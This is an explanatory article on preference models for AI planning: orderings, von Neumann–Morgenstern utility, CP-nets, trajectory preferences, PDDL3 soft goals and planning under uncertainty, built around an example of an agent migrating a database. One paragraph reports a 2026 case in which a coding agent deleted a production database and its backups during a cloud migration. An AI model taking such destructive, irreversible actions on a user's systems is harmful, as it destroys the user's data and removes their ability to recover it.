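# Preference models in planning and risk assessment for AI agents

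## Preferences, plans and uncertain outcomes

A preference model is a formal description of which outcomes are better than others and, in richer forms, how much better. Economists and philosophers developed most of the theory to study human choice. Researchers in artificial intelligence adopted it for automated planning, in which a program works out a course of action before anyone carries it out.

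Suppose an AI agent, a program that can run commands on a company's computers, has to move the company's customer database to a new server. The agent can move the database directly, which costs €10 and has a 2% chance of losing the data. Or it can back up the database first, which brings the total cost to €30 and reduces the chance of loss to 0.1%. Losing the data costs the company a further €800.

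The figures in this example are invented, but a similar case occurred in February 2026. The engineer Alexey Grigorev let a coding agent, Anthropic's Claude Code, run the commands for moving a website to Amazon's cloud, and the agent deleted the database behind his online courses. Grigorev writes in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More* that he had added the new site to an existing set-up, against the agent's advice, to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. The automatic backups disappeared with the database, which is a reason to give the backup plan in the example a small chance of loss rather than zero. Amazon's staff took about a day to restore the data from a copy he could not see. Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, adds that users can make the tool ask permission before certain actions, but some coders prefer to let it decide more for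 itself, partly to save time, and so they too accept a small chance of a large loss for a modest saving.

### From plans to lotteries

Planning programs, or planners, describe the world as a series of states. A state is the set of facts that hold at one moment, such as "the old server holds the database". An action has preconditions, the facts that must hold before the agent can take it, and effects, the facts that it adds and deletes. *Inspire or Predict?*, a study of how language models can assist planners, uses this standard scheme: *Inspire or Predict?* (2025) counts an action a as applicable in a state s when s contains all of a's preconditions, and the next state is then

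s′ = (s \ del(a)) ∪ add(a),

that is, the old facts minus the deleted ones plus the added ones. Moving the database might require that the new server is running. It deletes the fact that the old server holds the database and adds the fact that the new one does.

A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the present state to a goal. Its cost is the sum of the costs of its actions, which *GenePlan* (2026), a paper on generating plans with language models, writes as c(π) = c(a₁) + … + c(aₙ). The direct plan is a single move that costs €10. The backup plan costs €30, with €20 for a backup and €10 for the same move.

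Much of the field works on classical planning, which rests on strong assumptions. *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (2026) lists them: nothing changes except through the agent's actions, every action has a predictable result, the agent can observe the whole state, and the world changes in discrete steps. Under those assumptions, the example is easy to solve, but the solution is bad. If every move succeeds, the model leaves out data loss, and a planner looking for the cheapest plan compares €10 with €30 and makes a backup only if the goal includes one.

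To represent the danger, the model needs outcomes and probabilities. An outcome describes how things turn out in every respect that matters. Each of the four outcomes here specifies how much money is spent and what happens to the data.

| Outcome | Plan | Data | Total cost | Chance under that plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | direct move | safe | €10 | 98% |
| B | backup first | safe | €30 | 99.9% |
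| C | direct move | lost | €810 | 2% |
| D | backup first | lost | €830 | 0.1% |

Each plan is now what decision theorists call a lottery, a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each. The direct plan is [0.98: A, 0.02: C] and the backup plan is [0.999: B, 0.001: D].

One way to compare the two is by their expected cost, the average of the possible costs weighted by their probabilities:

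- direct move: €10 + 0.02 × €800 = €26
- backup first: €30 + 0.001 × €800 = €30.80

On this measure the direct move is better by €4.80. The company pays either €10 or €810 for a single direct move, so the €26 average becomes visible only over many moves. In a thousand direct moves, it would expect about 20 losses and a total cost of about €26,000, compared with one loss and €30,800 if it backed up every time.

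It is less clear whether a company that moves its database only once should care about that average. That depends on the company's preferences, and much of decision theory is about exactly what those preferences would have to be like for the average to matter.

### Preference orderings

The basic notion is a relation between two options, written X ≽ Y and read "X is at least as good as Y". The options may be outcomes, plans or lotteries. A preference ordering is such a relation over a whole set of options, and the other comparisons follow from it:

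- X is strictly better than Y (X ≻ Y) if X ≽ Y but not Y ≽ X.
- X and Y are equally good (X ∼ Y) if X ≽ Y and Y ≽ X. The agent is then indifferent between them.
- X and Y are incomparable if neither X ≽ Y nor Y ≽ X.

An ordering is complete if every pair X and Y is comparable, meaning that X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X. It is transitive if X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z imply X ≽ Z. A company that cares only about the total bill has a complete and transitive ordering of the four outcomes, A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ D.

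Indifference and incomparability are easy to confuse because in both cases the agent has no strict preference. Suppose that one way of moving a company's database lets an outside contractor read customers' addresses for an hour, while another takes the company's shop offline for a day. The managers cannot say that either is at least as good as the other. If the two options were equally good, any small improvement to one, such as making it €5 cheaper, would make it the better option. If the managers still cannot say which is better after the first option becomes €5 cheaper, the two were incomparable.

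The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) distinguishes three kinds of gap like this. Some have exactly one resolution, which the agent would reach with more knowledge or reflection. Some could be resolved in several ways, and others have no resolution, typically because the options differ in advantages that the agent cannot compare on a common scale. The managers may only need to find out what the contractor could do with the addresses, or they may know everything relevant and still have no way to weigh privacy against a day's sales.

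### Ordinal and cardinal utility

A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes so that better outcomes get higher numbers. For any finite set of outcomes, such a function exists exactly when the preference ordering is complete and transitive. If the numbers represent only the order, the utility is ordinal, and any other numbers in the same order work equally well. For example, outcomes A to D, ranked from best to worst, could have utilities 4, 3, 2 and 1, or 100, 99, 1 and 0.

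For choosing among sure outcomes that is enough. It fails as soon as the agent has to choose between lotteries. Take the expected utility of each plan, the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. With the first set of numbers the direct move wins:

- direct move: 0.98 × 4 + 0.02 × 2 = 3.96
- backup first: 0.999 × 3 + 0.001 × 1 = 2.998

With the second set the backup wins:

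- direct move: 0.98 × 100 + 0.02 × 1 = 98.02
- backup first: 0.999 × 99 + 0.001 × 0 = 98.901

Both sets represent the same ranking of the four outcomes, so the ranking does not determine which plan is better. The sets differ in the size of the gaps between outcomes. In the first set, the step from A down to B is as large as the step from B down to C. In the second, paying for an unneeded backup is minor compared with losing the data.

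Cardinal utility makes the sizes of those gaps meaningful, so the difference between B and C can be forty times the difference between A and B. The zero point and the unit remain arbitrary, as they are for temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit. If u is a cardinal utility function for some preferences, then so is a·u + b for any positive number a and any number b, and no other function is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) concludes that no outcome has an absolute utility and that, without further assumptions, nobody can compare one person's utilities with another's. A planner that adds the company's utility to its customers' therefore already relies on a choice about how much each side counts.

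Frank Ramsey in 1926, and later the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, proposed measuring the size of the gaps through choices between lotteries. The best outcome, A, is given a utility of 1 and the worst, D, a utility of 0. The company then chooses between B for certain and a lottery that yields A with probability p and D otherwise. The utility of B is the value of p at which the company is indifferent between the two. A company for which every euro counts the same would be indifferent at p = 800/820, or about 0.976, because the lottery then has an expected cost of €30, the same as B. By the same reasoning, C has a utility of 20/820, or about 0.024. A company with a greater dread of losing the data would need a higher p before it gave up the certainty of B, so B would have a higher utility for it.

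This notion of utility differs from the older one, in which utility was a quantity of pleasure and people preferred whatever gave them more of it. Around 1900 the economist Vilfredo Pareto objected that nobody could measure this quantity accurately, and he urged social scientists to use rankings instead. Von Neumann and Morgenstern brought back numbers whose differences are meaningful, but in their theory the preferences come first, and the theorist constructs the utilities to fit them.

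### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

The procedure for finding p takes for granted that the company ranks lotteries by their expected utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed in 1944 which preferences make that assumption correct. In what follows X, Y and Z may be outcomes or lotteries, and [p: X, 1−p: Z] is the lottery that gives X with probability p and Z otherwise. The theorem has four axioms:

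1. Completeness: X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X. The agent can compare any two lotteries.
2. Transitivity: if X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z.
3. Continuity: if X ≽ Y ≽ Z, then there is a probability p such that [p: X, 1−p: Z] ∼ Y. At the right odds, a gamble between the better and the worse option is exactly as good as the one in the middle.
4. Independence: for any Z and any p above 0, X ≽ Y if and only if [p: X, 1−p: Z] ≽ [p: Y, 1−p: Z]. Mixing the same third option into both sides, with the same probability, leaves their order as it was.

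The theorem needs independence to hold in both directions, but some statements of the axiom, including the one in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on decision theory, give only the left-to-right implication. For example, an agent might prefer a guaranteed success to every other prospect and be indifferent among the rest, whatever their odds of success. Its preferences satisfy the one-way version and the other three axioms, but no expected utility function fits them, because any function that ranked guaranteed success highest would also rank a 99% chance of success above a 1% chance.

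The theorem concerns a finite set of outcomes and all the lotteries over them, and it treats a lottery whose prizes are further lotteries as equivalent to the simple lottery with the same overall probabilities. An agent's preferences over these lotteries satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a function u such that, for any lotteries L and M,

L ≽ M if and only if EU(L) ≥ EU(M), where EU(L) = p₁u(o₁) + … + pₖu(oₖ)

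and p₁ to pₖ are the probabilities that L gives to its outcomes o₁ to oₖ. The function u is cardinal in the sense above: it is fixed except for its zero point and its unit.

The database example shows why this works. A company that values every euro equally finds B as good as a gamble with a 97.6% chance of A and otherwise D, so that gamble can replace B in the backup plan. The backup plan then becomes a 97.46% chance of A and otherwise D. Replacing C in the same way turns the direct plan into a 98.05% chance of A and otherwise D. Both plans are then gambles on the same two outcomes, so the company chooses the direct move, which has the higher chance of A. The two percentages are the plans' expected utilities.

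The result agrees with the comparison of €26 and €30.80 because expected cost is the special case in which utility falls linearly as cost rises. The textbook section *Preferences and Utility*, in *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, uses the term "expected monetary value agent" for an agent that ranks lotteries of money by their average. It notes that most people are not like this, since they would rather have $1 million than a coin toss for $2 million or nothing. Such people can still satisfy all four axioms, with a curved utility function.

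Critics have disputed each of the axioms, perhaps completeness most of all. *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (Aumann, 1962) develops a parallel theory without this axiom. The theorem also takes the probabilities as given. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage removed this limitation by deriving both probabilities and utilities from preferences. Expected utility is useful for planning because it can rank any set of uncertain plans by a single number. *A Framework for Decision-Theoretic Planning I* (Poole, 2013) accordingly combines a logical description of actions with probabilities and utilities, and defines the planning problem as finding the plan with the highest expected utility.

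### Prescribing choices and predicting them

A preference model can be used prescriptively or predictively. The company can build the model into its agent as a standard for what the agent should choose, which is a prescriptive use. An auditor can instead use it predictively, as a hypothesis about what the agent will choose.

The difference matters when the agent's behaviour doesn't match the model. Suppose the agent makes a backup every time. If the company meant the figures as a standard, the agent is at fault because it spends €4.80 more than it should on an average move. If the auditor meant them as a prediction, the agent has done nothing wrong and the auditor needs a better model. The agent may treat a loss as costing more than €800 (above about €1,053, the backup is cheaper on average), put the chance of a loss above 2%, or follow a habit that no set of costs and probabilities explains.

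The axioms are requirements on the agent in a prescriptive model and empirical claims about it in a predictive one. Observation can refute these claims, although completeness is hard to refute by watching choices alone, because an agent that has to act will always pick something. Neither use requires the agent to calculate anything. The theorem establishes only that someone can represent preferences that satisfy the axioms as maximizing expected utility, and an agent could satisfy them without using numbers internally.

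For humans, the two uses have led to separate theories. In an experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people chose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. Offered 200 lives saved for certain or a one-third chance of saving everyone, 72% took the certain option. When the same options were described as 400 deaths for certain or a one-third chance that nobody would die, only 22% took the certain option. Kahneman and Tversky developed prospect theory to describe how people choose. In this theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to their current position, and losses weigh about twice as much as gains. *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* accepts that prospect theory predicts human decisions better than utility theory does, but denies that this makes it the best guide for an artificial agent, and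 uses utility theory for the agent's planning.

The textbook adds that an agent that deals with people should take account of how they reason. If the database agent had to ask an administrator for approval, it would need to do this, because the administrator may well answer differently when told "98% of such moves succeed" than when told "2% of such moves destroy the data", although both describe the same lottery.

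## Preference orderings over plans

A company can usually say that it prefers a backup to no backup, and a low bill to a high one, long before it can quantify either preference. A planner can use such statements without numbers, but the resulting preference ordering ranks some pairs of plans and leaves others incomparable.

### Goals as preferences

A goal is the simplest preference statement in planning. It divides states into those that satisfy it and those that do not. A goal alone does not help a planner choose between two plans that both succeed, or decide what to do when no plan can succeed.

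Wellman and Doyle (1991), in *Preferential Semantics for Goals*, asked what a goal implies about an agent's preferences. Suppose the company gives its agent the goal "there is a backup". The goal can't mean that every outcome with a backup is better than every outcome without one. If it did, outcome D, in which the agent makes a backup but the company still loses its data and €830, would rank above outcome A, in which all goes well without a backup for €10.

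Wellman and Doyle therefore read a goal as a preference "other things being equal". Describe each outcome by whether it satisfies the condition g and by everything else about it, r. Then g is a goal if

(g, r) ≽ (not g, r)

for every r that can occur both with g and without it. If the company spends €30 and its data are safe, it is at least as well off with a backup as without one. When there are several goals, one outcome is at least as good as another if it satisfies every goal that the other satisfies and the two agree on everything the goals do not mention. Where each plan has a single predictable outcome, the same rule ranks plans.

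The rule leaves many comparisons undecided. It does not rank outcomes A and B, because they differ in cost as well as in the backup, and it does not rank two plans that each meet a different goal. Wellman and Doyle write that a unique choice in such cases requires specifying how strongly the agent prefers each goal.

Whether a condition counts as a goal can also depend on how the planner describes outcomes. Someone who wants to wear a raincoat only when out in the rain has neither "I wear a raincoat" nor its opposite as a goal, because the preference reverses with the weather. But if the description also includes "I wear a raincoat and am not in the rain" and "I do not wear a raincoat and am not in the rain" as separate features, then putting on or taking off the raincoat when not in the rain changes those features too, so everything else is no longer equal. Only comparisons in the rain remain,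 and "I wear a raincoat" becomes a goal. Wellman and Doyle suggest avoiding this by stating the goal conditionally or choosing a more basic one, such as "I am dry".

Planners also often split a goal into parts and pursue the parts separately. Wellman and Doyle show that this is invalid in general, because a combined condition can be a goal when its parts are not. For example, the company may want the new server to hold the database and the old server to be off. But it may not want the old server off, other things being equal, because that would close its shop if the new server did not hold the database.

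### CP-nets

Conditional preference networks, or CP-nets, can represent preferences that depend on circumstances. Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues (2011), in *CP-nets*, define a CP-net as a directed graph whose nodes are variables, the features of an outcome that matter to the user. An arrow from one variable to another means that the user's preference among the second variable's values can depend on the value of the first, called its parent. Each variable has a table that ranks its values for every combination of its parents' values, other things being equal.

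The simplest CP-net for the database has two variables and no arrows:

- Backup: backup ≻ no backup
- Cost: cheap ≻ dear

If we ignore the risk of data loss for now, the direct move gives "no backup, cheap" and the backup plan gives "backup, expensive". To compare these outcomes, a program looks for improving flips, each of which changes one variable to a value that its table ranks higher and leaves the other variables alone. In a CP-net without cycles, one outcome beats another exactly when a chain of improving flips leads from the worse outcome to the better one.

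- From "no backup, cheap", the only improving flip adds a backup and leads to "backup, cheap".
- From "backup, dear", the only improving flip lowers the cost and also leads to "backup, cheap".
- From "backup, cheap", there is no improving flip.

No chain connects the two plans' outcomes, so they are incomparable. The outcome "backup, cheap" is preferred to both, but no plan in the example provides a backup for €10.

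Complete rankings lead to the same result. A cautious company could rank the outcomes, from best to worst, as "backup, cheap", "backup, expensive", "no backup, cheap", "no backup, expensive". A thrifty company could swap the middle two. Both rankings fit the tables, and a CP-net ranks one outcome above another only if every complete ranking that fits its tables does so, so it leaves the middle two unranked. Boutilier and colleagues assume that the user has a complete ranking, so an unranked pair shows only that the user has not given enough information. The managers may know whether they would pay €20 for a backup, even though the CP-net does not include that preference.

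Arrows can close such gaps. Suppose the second variable is whether the agent asks an administrator before the move. The company prefers it to ask if there is no backup and to go ahead without asking if there is one. A single chain of improving flips now runs through all four outcomes:

"no backup, not asking" → "no backup, asking" → "backup, asking" → "backup, not asking"

The ordering is complete, and violating the preference for a backup is worse than violating the one about asking, even though the company never said which mattered more. The parent's priority follows from the "other things being equal" reading, as Boutilier and colleagues point out with some surprise. In larger networks, however, two violations further down may be incomparable with one higher up.

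People can also contradict themselves without noticing. Suppose the company is indifferent between two new servers, but prefers to move during the day if it chooses the first and at night if it chooses the second. Then a daytime move to the first server is better than a night-time move to the first, which is as good as a night-time move to the second. That is better than a daytime move to the second, which is as good as a daytime move to the first. No ranking fits these statements, because a daytime move to the first server would have to be better than itself. This kind of contradiction cannot occur if all the tables give strict rankings and the arrows form no cycle.

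A program can find the best outcome in a CP-net without cycles by going through the variables from parents to children and setting each to its best value given its parents' values. This takes time proportional to the number of variables, and it also works when some variables already have fixed values. But a planner's actions link variables (making a backup, for example, adds to the cost), so the planner often has to compare the outcomes it can reach.

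That comparison can be much harder, because searching for a chain of flips is itself a planning problem. Each flip acts like an action, with the parents' values as preconditions and the better value as the effect. The difficulty depends on the shape of the graph, shown here for variables with two values each and, in the first three rows, a limited number of parents:

| Graph | Testing whether one outcome beats another |
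|---|---|
| Tree (each variable has at most one parent) | time grows with the square of the number of variables |
| No loops, even if the direction of the arrows is ignored | polynomial time |
| At most one directed path between any two variables | NP-complete |
| Any graph, including cycles | PSPACE-complete |

No known method solves NP-complete problems in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. PSPACE-complete problems, which include classical planning, are at least as hard. The first three results come from Boutilier and colleagues. *The Computational Complexity of Dominance and Consistency in CP-Nets* (Goldsmith, Lang and colleagues, 2014) proves the last one and shows that checking a CP-net for contradictions is equally hard.

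An easier test is sometimes enough. For any two outcomes in a network without cycles, a program can quickly find one that it can rank above the other without contradicting the tables. A shop could sort its products for a customer this way. A planner that has to show that one plan is better than another still needs the harder test.

### Preferences about the course of a plan

The order of events in a plan can matter as much as its final state. An agent that moves a database before backing it up still ends with a backup, but has none to restore from if the move fails.

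In the mid-2000s, Son and Pontelli, in *Planning with Preferences using Logic Programming*, developed a language called PP for preferences about a plan's whole trajectory, the sequence of states and actions from start to finish. Its simplest statements are basic desires. They combine facts about states and the occurrence of actions with "next", "always", "until" and "eventually". The company could write

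always(not (occ(move) and not backup)),

where occ(move) means that the agent's next action is the move. The formula holds if the agent never starts the move while there is no backup. A plan that backs up afterwards fails it.

A plan that satisfies a desire ranks above one that does not, but both are acceptable if they reach the goal. Son and Pontelli describe a traveller who wants to get to the airport and would rather take a taxi than drive. If there is no taxi, the traveller drives, but there would be no plan if taking a taxi were part of the goal.

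PP also lets users rank desires that may conflict and combine several such rankings. Son and Pontelli implemented it with answer set programming, in which a program states a problem as logical rules and a solver finds the sets of facts that satisfy them. Each set corresponds to a plan. In *Answer Set Planning*, Son, Pontelli and colleagues (2022) say one advantage of this approach is that developers can add a user's preferences as rules alongside those for the planning problem.

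Bienvenu, Fritz and McIlraith (2011), in *Specifying and computing preferred plans*, objected that purely ordinal rankings can be combined in only a few ways and leave many outcomes incomparable. Their language extends PP by attaching a value to each alternative in a ranking, with lower values for better alternatives. A plan receives the value of the best-ranked alternative it satisfies.

Their example is Claire, who is tired and wants dinner. She gives spaghetti a value of 0, pizza 0.4 and crêpes 0.5. On convenience, she gives takeaway 0, cooking without leaving home 0.2, a restaurant 0.7 and cooking after a shopping trip 0.9. Four plans then compare as follows:

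| Plan | Food | Convenience | Worse of the two | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order pizza | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Cook crêpes at home | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Eat spaghetti at a restaurant | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Go shopping and cook spaghetti | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The language can combine the two preferences in several ways, which give different orderings. If Claire wants both satisfied, each plan gets the worse of its two values, and crêpes come second. If she adds the values, crêpes tie with the restaurant. If food has lexical priority, so that no gain in convenience makes up for any loss in food, the restaurant comes first and crêpes last.

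Each of these rules gives a complete ordering. The values can be labels from "best" to "worst" instead of numbers, unless the rule adds them up. But taking the worse of two labels still requires assuming that "bad" food is as bad as "bad" convenience. The company in the CP-net had not made this kind of comparison between unlike things. Lexical priority avoids the comparison, but it lets the smallest difference in food override everything else.

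Bienvenu and colleagues built a planner, PPlan, to find the best plans under such preferences. PPlan used best-first search, building plans forward from the initial state and always extending the partial plan that looked most promising, up to a maximum length. After each action, it rewrote the preference formula to keep only the requirements on the rest of the plan, so it did not have to recheck the whole history.

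PPlan rated each partial plan at least as highly as the best complete plan that could extend it. Suppose the agent should, if possible, avoid moving the database without a backup. A partial plan that starts by moving the database directly can no longer satisfy this preference, so its rating gets worse. One that starts with a backup still can, so it keeps the best rating and the search continues from there. Because PPlan never underrated a partial plan, a complete plan that reached the top of the list was at least as good as any other plan within the length limit.

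Desires about the whole trajectory do not make planning harder in the worst case. Bienvenu and colleagues explain that deciding whether any plan satisfies such a desire is PSPACE-complete in the standard finite setting, as classical planning is. Other planners of the time used PDDL3, an extension of the common planning language that scores plans with a numeric metric.

### Uncertain outcomes

All of these methods assume that a plan has one known outcome. If plans are lotteries over outcomes, the planner has to compare probability distributions. It cannot use expected utility in the usual way, because no single utility function represents an ordering in which some outcomes are incomparable.

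Rahmani, Kulkarni and Fu (2022), in *Probabilistic Planning with Partially Ordered Preferences over Temporal Goals*, developed a method for planning with incomplete preferences. They say an agent's preferences might be incomplete because it may have to act before it has all the information, for example after losing contact with a server, or because the options may have no common standard of comparison.

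Their method uses a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of states, actions, transition probabilities and usually rewards, in which the next state depends only on the present state and action. Here an ordering of goals takes the place of the rewards. The agent also needs a policy, a rule that names an action for every situation it may meet, because a fixed sequence of actions cannot react to chance events. The method has four steps:

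1. It represents the preferences as an automaton, a simple machine that changes state as events occur and so keeps track of which goals the agent has achieved. An ordinary automaton only accepts or rejects a sequence of events. A preference automaton has an ordering over groups of its states, and the group in which a sequence ends determines how good that sequence is.
2. It combines the automaton with the MDP, so that each state records both the situation and the relevant part of the history.
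3. For each group, it sets a separate objective: to maximize the probability of ending in that group or a better one.
4. It looks for Pareto-optimal policies, those for which no other policy does better on one objective without doing worse on another.

Rahmani and colleagues prove that these policies are undominated under the weak stochastic ordering. One policy dominates another in this ordering if, for every outcome x, it is at least as likely to produce an outcome at least as good as x, and for some x it is more likely to do so.

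Take the company whose managers could not compare a contractor reading customers' addresses with a day's closure of the shop. There are three possible outcomes: a clean move, exposure of the addresses, and closure. A clean move is better than either of the others, and those two are incomparable. The weak stochastic ordering compares the probabilities in the last three columns:

| Policy | Clean / exposure / closure | Clean | Clean or exposure | Clean or closure |
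|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use the contractor | 90% / 10% / 0% | 90% | 100% | 90% |
| Take the shop offline | 90% / 0% / 10% | 90% | 90% | 100% |
| Mix the two methods | 80% / 10% / 10% | 80% | 90% | 90% |

The first two policies both dominate the third, since each has values at least as high in every column and higher in two. Neither of the first two dominates the other.

The ordering leaves many policies unranked. A policy with a 99% chance of a clean move and a 1% chance of closure does not dominate using the contractor, because its chance of "clean or exposure" is 99%, while the contractor's is 100%. This would be true even if the contractor exposed the addresses nine times out of ten. Managers who cannot compare one exposure with one closure might easily compare a 90% chance of exposure with a 1% chance of closure, but the ordering cannot represent that judgement.

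With a fourth outcome, the ordering can also rank policies badly. Suppose losing the data is worse than the other three outcomes. Policy X gives a 50% chance of a clean move and a 50% chance of losing the data. Policy Y gives a 50% chance of exposure and a 50% chance of closure. X has the higher chance of a clean move, and the two policies tie at 50% on both "clean or exposure" and "clean or closure". X therefore dominates Y under the definition, even though only X risks losing the data.

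This happens because the definition never compares the policies' chances of avoiding data loss. It checks only sets of the form "x or better", and "clean, exposure or closure" is not such a set for any single x. The probability of this set is 50% under X and 100% under Y, so a stricter ordering that also checked it would leave the two incomparable. Rahmani and colleagues mention other stochastic orderings as possible future work. The choice of ordering matters for an agent that can cause serious damage, because a planner that discards every dominated policy would discard the safer one here.

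Rahmani and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot bee with enough battery for 12 steps, in a garden where rain and a bird could delay it. The best outcome was to pollinate tulips first and then another kind of flower. Pollinating only tulips was incomparable with pollinating two kinds starting with daisies or orchids, and doing less than any of these was worst. They drew 100 random sets of weights for the objectives and computed a policy for each. None of the 100 policies dominated another. One achieved the best outcome 24% of the time and pollinated only tulips 74% of the time, while another was certain to pollinate two kinds, starting with daisies or orchids. The weights were used to find different undominated policies, but anyone who picks a policy by setting weights also puts numbers on the trade-offs between objectives.

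In the garden example, combining the MDP with the automaton produced 36,649 states and took almost seven minutes on a desktop-class processor. When the robot's own movements were unreliable too, this step took about 35 minutes.

Researchers have since applied preference automata to settings with several agents. *Sequential Decision Making in Stochastic Games with Incomplete Preferences over Temporal Objectives* (2025) uses them for games in which chance affects the results of the players' moves. *Privacy-preserving Nash Equilibrium Synthesis with Partially Ordered Temporal Objectives* (2025) uses them to look for Nash equilibria, combinations of strategies in which no agent can do better by changing only its own. However, according to *Automata Learning of Preferences over Temporal Logic Formulas from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025), most planning methods that use preferences still assume they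 are complete, meaning that the user can compare every pair of outcomes.

### Choosing among undominated plans

A plan is undominated if no available plan is better. Under a complete ordering, all undominated plans are equally good, so the planner can return any of them, but under an incomplete ordering they may differ in important ways. In the CP-net for the database, both the direct move and the backup plan are undominated.

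*Representing and Reasoning with Qualitative Preferences for Compositional Systems* (Santhanam, Basu and Honavar, 2014) distinguishes algorithms that guarantee to return only undominated options, all undominated options, or at least one. If a person makes the final choice, the planner should ideally return every undominated option and nothing else. There may be too many to return, as in the garden, where Rahmani and colleagues note that computing the full set is generally infeasible. Choosing which few to show a user whose preferences are only partly known is then a separate problem.

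If the agent has to act on its own, it can respect the stated preferences by choosing any undominated plan, but its choice may then depend on the planner's search order. A planner that tries short plans first will find the one-action direct move before the two-action backup plan. If it stops there, the company will never get a backup, even though the company's preferences don't favour going without one.

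How the planner should handle a gap in the company's preferences depends on the kind of gap. If the company has not said enough, the planner can ask whether a backup is worth an extra €20. The company can answer without a full utility function, and its answer settles this choice. If the options have no common scale, as with privacy and a day's sales, the question of which is better may have no answer. Philosophers and economists dispute whether a rational agent can have such gaps, but a planner that meets one should at least report what would be lost under each option, or follow a default that the company chose in advance.

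## Soft goals and action costs in planners

A CP-net cannot rank the direct move against the backup plan because it doesn't represent how much a backup is worth. If the company can assign a number to that value, a planner can use soft goals. Unlike a hard goal, which every valid plan must meet, a soft goal may go unmet, but a plan should meet it if the gain is worth the cost.

### Net benefit

In the database example, the hard goal is that the new server holds the database. Suppose the company also has two soft goals. Keeping a second copy of the data is worth €25 to it, and freeing the old server for other work is worth €12. The direct move costs €10 and frees the old server. The backup plan costs €30 and puts the second copy on the old server, which stays in use. A third plan achieves both soft goals for €36 by following the backup plan and then transferring the second copy to archive storage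 for another €6.

The net benefit of a plan π is the total utility of the soft goals it achieves minus its cost:

u(π) = Σ u(p) − c(π), where the sum covers every soft goal p that holds when π ends.

The subtraction requires utilities and costs in the same unit, here euros.

- direct move: 12 − 10 = 2
- backup first: 25 − 30 = −5
- both soft goals: 37 − 36 = 1

The direct move wins by €1. The third plan costs €26 more than the direct move and gains a copy worth €25, so it would win if the company valued the copy at more than €26. The backup plan cannot win at any value of the copy, because spending another €6 always frees a server worth €12.

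Like classical planning, this calculation leaves out the 2% chance of losing the data. The €25 therefore has to include the value of whatever protection the copy offers. In the example, a backup reduces the expected loss from €16 to €0.80, which accounts for €15.20 of the €25. The remaining €9.80 would have to come from other uses of the copy.

A planner that maximizes net benefit has to choose goals and find a low-cost plan for them, and it cannot always do one before the other. In *Anytime Heuristic Search for Partial Satisfaction Planning*, Benton, Do and Kambhampati (2008) give the example of a truck with three packages and four possible deliveries, worth 50, 100, 300 and 100. A planner that first selects all four goals and then looks for a plan will fail because there are not enough packages. The best plan leaves out the delivery worth 50. Their planner, SapaPS, considers different sets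 of goals during the search. If there are no hard goals, every partial plan is valid, so SapaPS can keep the best plan found so far and return it whenever time runs out.

### Preferences in PDDL3

Most planners read their problems in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. Gerevini and Long, in *Preferences and Soft Constraints in PDDL3*, added soft goals to it for the international planning competition of 2006. The company's goals could look like this:

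```
(:goal (and (on database new-server)
            (preference copy (has-copy database))
            (preference freed (free old-server))))
(:metric minimize (+ (total-cost)
                     (* 25 (is-violated copy))
                     (* 12 (is-violated freed))))
```

The first condition is a hard goal. The other two are named preferences, and the expression "is-violated copy" equals 1 if the plan ends without a second copy and 0 if it ends with one. The metric adds the weights of the violated preferences to the cost of the plan's actions. The total is 35 for the direct move, 42 for the backup plan and 36 for the plan that does both. PDDL3 adds a penalty for each missed goal, while net benefit adds a reward for each achieved one, but both rank the plans in the same order.

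Small differences in wording can change the metric. Gerevini and Long use the example of tourists who should all visit Paris. If the preference is "every tourist visits Paris" and three tourists miss it, the plan has one violation. If each tourist has a separate preference under a shared name, the plan has three violations. A user who wants the penalty to grow with the number of tourists who miss Paris needs the second form.

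Preferences in PDDL3 can also concern the whole course of a plan, through operators such as "always", "sometime", "at-most-once", "within" (for deadlines) and "sometime-before". The language restricts these conditions to facts about states, so the company cannot refer to the act of moving the database, as it could in Son and Pontelli's language PP. It can write

```
(preference early (sometime-before (on database new-server)
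                                   (has-copy database)))
```

which requires a copy to exist at some point before the database reaches the new server. This is slightly weaker than the formula in PP, because a plan that makes a copy and deletes it again before the move also satisfies it.

A planner never violates a hard condition to satisfy a soft preference, however large the preference's weight. *Configuration Migration Planning through Decoupled Modeling and Searching* (Wang, Zhang and Mahajan, 2026) gives an example from Smoothie, a system that plans changes to large computer networks. Smoothie works out which intermediate states of the network are safe, writes them into a PDDL problem as preconditions, and passes the problem to an existing planner. It found a safe order of updates for a real migration on which a company's engineers had spent a month. The engineers noted that the plan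 would temporarily reduce the number of equivalent routes for traffic. Wang and colleagues added a preference against this, but Smoothie returned the same plan because the preference conflicted with a safety condition.

Users seem to want both hard and soft constraints. In *U-Define* (2026), a study of planning with language models, participants found the tool less useful and less satisfying when they could set only hard constraints. Seven participants valued soft constraints for adapting a plan to changing needs, but five complained that the tool's explanations of these constraints were wordy or read like opinions.

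### Compiling soft goals away

Many planners can minimize the sum of action costs but cannot handle a metric that depends on which facts hold at the end. Keyder and Geffner (2014), in *Soft Goals Can Be Compiled Away*, a research note that first appeared in 2009, showed how to rewrite a problem with soft goals as one with only hard goals and action costs. The rewriting has four steps:

1. Add a fact called "normal mode", true at the start, and make it a precondition of every original action.
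2. Add an action called "end", which costs nothing and replaces normal mode with "end mode". No action restores normal mode, so the original actions are no longer available after "end".
3. For each soft goal p, add a new hard goal p′, which means that the plan has accounted for p.
4. Provide two ways to achieve p′ in end mode. The action "collect p" costs nothing and requires p to be true. The action "forgo p" costs u(p) and requires p to be false. Each of them uses up a fact that no action restores, so a plan can account for each soft goal only once.

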